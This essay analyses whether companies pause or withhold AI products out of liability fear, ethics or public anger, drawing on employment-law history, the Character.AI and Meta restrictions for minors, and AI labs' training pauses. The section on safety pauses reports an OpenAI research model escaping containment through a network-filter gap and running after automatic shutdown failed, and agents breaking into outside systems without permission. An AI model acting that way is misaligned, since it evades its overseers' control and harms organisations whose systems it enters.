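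Greenberg notes in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices* that a doctor who adopts a new device early takes on some malpractice risk, especially if it departs from usual treatment and the patient does badly. A company that uses AI could look careless in the same way if banning chatbots were usual practice, but employers' bans were never common enough for that. Even in 2024, most organisations in Cisco's survey had no ban.

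Most employers banned chatbots to protect confidential information, so the bans would be useful evidence in a dispute over a leaked trade secret but poor evidence that a radiologist who used approved software had endangered a patient.

A company's own ban may affect its liability more than other companies' bans do. If a hospital forbids chatbots in clinical work, a doctor uses one anyway, and the patient sues, the patient's lawyer will try to show the jury the hospital's rule. Many American courts admit such rules as evidence of what the hospital thought was safe, though a rule does not set the standard of care by itself. A hospital that writes a stricter rule than the law requires may therefore make its staff easier to sue, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague guidance.

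More likely, not using AI will come to look careless. Most doctors in the American Medical Association's survey already used AI at work, but most often to summarise research, which doesn't establish a custom of using it to find brain bleeds. A custom would have to develop separately for each use, which could happen within a few years if a tool is cheap and works well.

Formal standards may matter sooner than custom. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026), which surveys reported court decisions, argues that people who debate AI standards concentrate on regulation and miss how standards work in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Hurwitz and Lu think tort law is the area of law most likely to govern harm from AI. A company that can prove it followed a recognised testing standard has more definite evidence to show a jury than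 its competitors' practices.

Legislatures can also make custom irrelevant. Illinois banned AI therapy even though many people had already used therapy chatbots. The EU's new product liability rules impose strict liability, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it was as careful as its competitors.

### Labels and consent forms

The sociologist Lauren Edelman identified a more direct way that companies shape the law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers had to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These showed that employers were paying attention to the law, whether or not they changed how employers treated people.

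*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) found that personnel specialists recommended complaint procedures as protection against lawsuits before courts had given them much reason to. Employers adopted the procedures, which gradually came to provide that protection. In 1998, the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. An employer cannot use this defence if a supervisor's harassment led to dismissal or something similar.

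*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined about 1,000 federal court rulings from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the existence of anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the procedures worked. The same could happen with AI, because a judge may find it much easier to check for a risk policy and a signed consent form than to work out whether a company's model is safe.

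The clearest AI example is robots.txt, a small file that lists the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid. Programmers began using it in 1994 by informal agreement, and no law required anyone to obey it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to follow these files when they collect training data. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's copyright duties.

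AI labels have only partly followed a similar course. The European Commission proposed mandatory labels for deepfakes in April 2021, before Valve began requiring developers to disclose AI content on Steam in January 2024, so the EU did not get the idea from Valve. Companies have had more influence on the technical details. California's AI Transparency Act, as signed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-made pictures, video and audio. The marks must be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards", which leaves much of their design to the industry. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies had set up a group to write such a standard in 2021.

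Texas gives credit for internal procedures, much as the Supreme Court did in its harassment rulings. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The law names one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, wrote with a good deal of advice from industry. Edelman's findings suggest that a company could follow the steps on paper and still release a harmful product.

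It is harder to tell whether the law followed companies on consent forms. Kaiser Permanente required patients' consent for AI scribes in 2024, and Illinois required written consent for recording therapy sessions in 2025. But Illinois already had a general law against secretly recording private conversations, and therapists had long asked before taping a session. The legislature probably would have required consent even if no hospital had written a form for AI scribes.

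Courts and legislatures have also rejected practices that companies used widely. European websites often asked for consent to tracking with a pre-ticked box, until the Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that this was not valid consent. Facebook turned on face recognition by default and let users switch it off, but Illinois law required written consent in advance, and the company settled a class action under that law. In both cases the law already set some requirements for consent. The employers Edelman studied had more influence because the Civil Rights Act had left them to work out what compliance looked like.

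## Telling liability from ethics as the reason for a hold

The complaint procedures that Edelman studied looked the same whether an employer wrote them to protect its staff or to protect itself in court. Holds can also look the same whatever the motive. A company that keeps children away from a chatbot may be worried about the children, lawsuits from their parents, or both.

A company's motive for a hold helps predict what it will do next. If it fears only liability, it should lift the hold soon after a court or legislature removes the legal risk, but a favourable ruling should make little difference if it objects to the harm itself. The motive also affects whom the hold protects. An illustrator usually can't sue over a picture that imitates her style without copying any of her work, so a game store that worries only about lawsuits has no reason to protect her.

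Companies' own explanations are weak evidence. Concern for customers sounds better than fear of a jury, and a company facing lawsuits may avoid calling its product dangerous because the claimants would quote it. Some companies also give more than one reason, or change the reason and keep the rule, as Springer Nature did with AI images. What a company does is usually better evidence, and five tests can help:

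- Does the hold vary with local law?
- Does it loosen when someone else bears the loss?
- Does it outlast legal clearance?
- Does it cost the firm real revenue?
- Does it cover harms with no legal remedy?

A company that fears liability would be expected to restrict its product where the legal risk is high and sell it elsewhere. Ring, for example, withholds face recognition in Illinois and offers it in Indiana. But a single rule for everywhere can be cheaper to run, so a worldwide hold is weaker evidence of ethics than a partial hold is of liability. Suppose that 90% of companies acting on ethics would apply a hold everywhere, as would 40% of those acting on liability. Someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely should put the chance of an ethical one at 69% after seeing a worldwide hold (90/130) and at 14% after seeing a partial one (10/70).

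If a company lifts a hold as soon as a supplier, an insurer or a customer agrees to pay for any harm, it was probably worried about liability, because the agreement changes who pays without making anyone safer. Valve's policy change fits this pattern, since it accepted AI artwork once developers promised that the artwork was lawful. The test can mislead if the supplier offering to pay also has a safer product.

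If a company kept a hold after the law had clearly permitted the product, that would be the best evidence of a motive other than liability. Courts and legislatures have rarely given such clear permission, so outsiders can seldom use this test. Even when they can, the motive might be commercial rather than ethical. The photographers who own Stocksy, for example, would have a commercial reason to refuse generated images whatever the courts decided.

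The revenue a company gives up is weak evidence of its motive unless it is compared with the liability the company avoids. In the earlier example of an AI feature, the company gave up $8m of early profit to avoid an expected loss of $15m, which was ordinary prudence. If it had given up $20m to avoid the same loss, liability could not have been its only reason. Amazon's halt on face recognition for police seems to have cost it very little, so it is poor evidence that Amazon acted on principle.

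Finally, a company that fears only lawsuits has no need to prevent harms that nobody can sue over, whether because they are too small, too hard to prove, or lawful. A hold that closely follows the boundaries of the law therefore seems meant to limit liability, while one that goes well beyond them suggests some other concern.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them made by other users. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to one of these characters, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

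| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A federal judge in Florida lets most of Garcia's claims go ahead |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI; the FTC demands information from Character.AI, Meta and five other companies |
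| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces a pause on its AI characters for teenagers |
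| February 2026 | New Mexico's case against Meta over child safety is due for trial |

According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI phased in its ban by first limiting under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then lowering the limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. According to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026), Meta said teenagers would lose access to its characters "until the updated experience is ready" and that the new version would have parental controls.

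Both restrictions are holds only in a loose sense, because neither company was waiting for a ruling or a statute. But the law was unsettled when they acted. The Florida judge had treated Character.AI's app as a product for some of Garcia's claims, and had declined at that early stage to rule that a chatbot's words are protected speech. No appeals court had reviewed either point, and none would in that case because it settled.

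SB 243 settled a smaller part of the question. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed the bill, the governor vetoed a stricter one that would have kept minors away from many companion chatbots. California had therefore just decided against requiring anything as strict as the ban that Character.AI announced 16 days later.

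#### What the timing shows

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors about a year after it learned from Garcia's lawsuit that a child had died. A company that cared only about the danger to children could have acted much sooner, so the delay is evidence that ethics was not the only reason for the restriction. However, the company may have believed that its separate model for teenagers would be safe enough.

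The timing can't show how much of the change was due to legal pressure, because a lawsuit also informs a company about harm. Garcia's complaint included parts of her son's conversations, so a conscientious director who read it would have learned of the harm when the company's lawyers learned of the claim. The events of autumn 2025 also came too close together to separate their effects. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the FTC sent its demands, more families sued, California adopted its law and two senators introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

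Meta's timing looks more suspicious. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports that Meta announced the pause shortly before the New Mexico trial, and that its lawyers were trying to exclude testimony about its chatbots. The FTC and the Texas attorney general were also investigating. But Meta had already announced "temporary" limits on what its chatbots would discuss with minors in 2025, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports, and had previewed the parental controls that October. The pause could have been a planned next step that happened to fall just before the trial.

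A pause prevents new claims but can't undo liability for past conversations. American courts generally don't let claimants use a later safety measure as proof that the company was careless before, because that would discourage companies from fixing their products. A company can therefore pause during a lawsuit without giving the other side much evidence to use against it, and pausing may make it look better to the jury and the press.

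The settlements are also weak evidence of why Character.AI banned minors. The American Bazaar reported them on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect. A company that had banned minors only to get a better settlement might have lifted the ban afterwards, but fear of liability would also have been a reason to keep it, because other families could still sue.

#### The five tests applied

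Both restrictions applied far beyond California. MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* describes Meta's pause as global, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists Character.AI's ban in its guide to the service. This is weak evidence that the reason was ethics rather than liability. Australia is an imperfect test because the regulator had already demanded information from Character.AI and was about to introduce rules on companion chatbots. A country with no such rules and few lawsuits would be a better test.

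Neither company can easily make someone else bear the loss. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so a waiver signed by a 15-year-old is worth little, and many American states won't enforce a parent's waiver of a child's right to sue. Character.AI gave parents no way to let their children back in. Meta planned to restore the characters with controls that let parents turn off private chats. Those controls could protect children, but they would also let Meta's lawyers ask why a parent had left the chats on.

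The law has not clearly permitted what the companies are holding back, so no hold has had the chance to outlast legal clearance. SB 243 comes closest to clearance, since it allows companion chatbots to talk to minors under certain conditions. But its duties add to existing law, so a company that met all of them could still face a wrongful death suit. Liability can therefore explain why Character.AI went further than the statute.

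Character.AI seems to have given up some revenue, but probably less than it stood to lose in court. It said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had reported being under 18, and its chief executive said in 2025 that it was on course for about $50m a year in revenue. If teenagers brought in as much revenue per person as other users, the ban would cost at most $5m a year, and losing one wrongful death case could cost more. The company could also lose future adult customers because of the ban, which this estimate leaves out. Meta gave up even less in proportion to its size, because it earns most of its money from advertising and kept teenagers on its apps.

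The strongest sign of an ethical motive at Character.AI is its stated concern about harms with no legal remedy. The company said it had considered how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. A teenager who sleeps less and sees fewer friends because of a chatbot would rarely have a case worth bringing. A company worried only about lawsuits could have concentrated on conversations about sex and suicide, though it might not have trusted its filters to catch them all.

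Meta's concern seems to have been narrower. MediaPost notes that teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant, so a lonely teenager could still talk to it for hours. An assistant without an invented personality may well be less addictive, but Meta's pause does less than Character.AI's ban to keep teenagers from spending too much time with a chatbot.

Liability alone would have been enough reason for both decisions. Character.AI's ban was broader, which makes it more plausible that the company also acted out of concern for children. There is less evidence of such concern at Meta.

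### Pauses for safety

OpenAI paused its most advanced work in September 2026 for a technical reason, so the pause was not a hold by the usual definition. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

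The pause covered training, evaluations and the use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition did not refer to any outside event, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the condition was met. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, includes a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

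OpenAI had also slowed down that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and the company found signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

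These pauses look motivated more by ethics than by liability. No law required them, and the political pressure in Washington was mixed. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The pauses also protected strangers who might never have a claim if a dangerous model harmed them, because they couldn't trace the damage to OpenAI.

Liability still can't be ruled out. OpenAI's agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission, which can lead to lawsuits and break computer crime laws. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed fines of up to $1m when a large developer breaks its published safety framework. A fine that size would matter little to OpenAI, but the law can turn a voluntary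 promise into a legal duty.

Some critics doubted that OpenAI was giving up much. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that the company was short of computing power when it began talking about a slowdown. It had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company gives up less by pausing training if it can use the freed computers to serve existing customers. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) also suspected that the September pause was partly public relations.

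OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced that same month, is harder to dismiss in this way, because the company could have started selling the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent that exceeds its instructions could also injure a customer who would sue, so concern about safety and concern about liability would have led to the same decision.

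Anthropic's delay was a clearer case of acting before something went wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

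Outsiders can't easily check this account, because they can't see when the training would otherwise have started or whether Anthropic was ready to start it. Alongside the delay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access much like an employee's. The laws would also limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves and control the pace of the most advanced development. A law that could slow or halt every company's models would keep Anthropic from falling behind its competitors when it slowed its own.

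That is a commercial interest, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because someone who truly thought the race was dangerous would also want the rules to bind every company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see, and he considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate". A company can therefore act for ethical reasons and still do less than its critics think ethics requires.

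### Public anger as a third motive

A company may also stop because it has made people angry. In October 2026, Meta planned new terms for business accounts that would have let it train its AI on content from their websites. Journalists and other users objected. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. In early November it paused the terms and said it was still consulting "stakeholders".

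Legal pressure contributed to this retreat. A Norwegian court had temporarily suspended the terms in a case supported by 180 media companies, and Britain's competition authority had said it would investigate. But the Norwegian order didn't require Meta to stop in Brazil or the United States. Meta paused the terms everywhere, perhaps because it expected more injunctions or because it was already losing more goodwill over the dispute than the data was worth.

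A company that fears public anger can look much like an ethical one in the five tests. It may restrict a product worldwide and protect people who have no right to sue, because they can still complain loudly. The difference should appear once the public loses interest. The Meta document that proposed launching face recognition while critics were busy elsewhere suggests that public anger can restrain a company only while people are paying attention.

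### Whether liability is a good guide to caution

Some people think the motive matters little as long as the law makes harm expensive. On this view, a selfish company that expects to pay for every injury will take the same care as a kind one, so nobody has to judge its character. David Sacks holds a version of this view. According to Constantin, he argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the leading AI companies, and that the companies should stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability.

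Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, agrees that liability is a good tool but thinks it needs strengthening. He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable for some kinds of harm. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an accident shows that a developer risked something far worse.

No company can pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $100m of harm, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1tn. The expected harm is $1m a year from the smaller accident and $10m from the catastrophe. But a developer with only $10bn can lose no more than that, so the catastrophe's expected cost to the developer is just $100,000 a year. Liability therefore makes it account for only $1.1m of the $11m of expected harm.

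A court can't collect the missing $9.9m a year after the catastrophe, but it could collect that money after the ordinary accident. That accident has a 1% chance of happening, so the court would have to add $990m in punitive damages ($9.9m divided by 1%). An accident that did $100m of damage would then cost the developer $1.09bn, giving the developer a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe too.

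This works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents, or at least reveal the danger, also reduce the chance of large ones. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right addition would be about $99m, a tenth as much. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. Judges or legislators would therefore have to change the law before Weil's proposal could fully work.

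Critics of relying on liability can also point to harms too small to sue over. If a chatbot costs 5 million people $20 each, the total is $100m, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine the claims, though many companies' terms of service require customers to bring disputes individually.

A company can also reduce its liability without making anyone much safer. Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would verify ages. The company can tell a court that it tried to keep minors out even if a 15-year-old gets past the check, and a teenager who is blocked may move to a less careful company's chatbot.

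Companies can be held liable for harm their products cause, but usually not for the benefits people lose when a product is withheld. A teenager who used Character.AI to practise a foreign language can't sue over losing access, and patients rarely sue a hospital for not buying a useful AI tool. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore tend to withhold some products that do more good than harm, especially if most of the benefit goes to others.

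In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that following the new rules he proposes shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This answers part of Sacks's complaint, because Amodei doesn't want an approval process to replace product liability. But Amodei disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

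Their position seems right, because liability depends on someone being able to recognise the harm, prove its cause and collect the money. Harm to minors from chatbots comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since parents have a strong reason to sue and the conversations leave a written record. If a model helps cause a disaster, there might be no such record, or no company able to pay. For that kind of harm, the public has to rely on regulation or on developers who will stop voluntarily.

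The table applies the five tests to Character.AI, Meta and four holds from other trades. "Untested" means no event has yet allowed outsiders to judge.

| Hold | Varies with local law? | Loosens when others bear the loss? | Outlasts legal clearance? | Costs real revenue? | Covers harms with no remedy? | Likeliest motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, AI art on Steam | No | Yes, after developers' promises | Untested; ended first | Some | No | Liability |
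| Amazon, face recognition for police | Unclear | No; police already bear most of it | Untested | Very little | Yes, such as unwanted surveillance | Reputation, perhaps some principle |
| Springer Nature, AI images | No | Partly, for contracted agencies | Untested, but outlasted its stated legal reason | Little | Yes, such as misled readers | Research integrity and liability |
| Apple, Siri AI on EU iPhones | Yes | Untested | Untested | Unknown | Unclear | The DMA, or bargaining over it |
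| Character.AI, open-ended chat for under-18s | No | No | Untested; stricter than SB 243 | Some, probably less than the liability avoided | Yes, such as overuse | Liability, probably with some ethics |
| Meta, AI characters for teenagers | No | Perhaps, through parental controls | Untested | Little | Partly | Liability and reputation |
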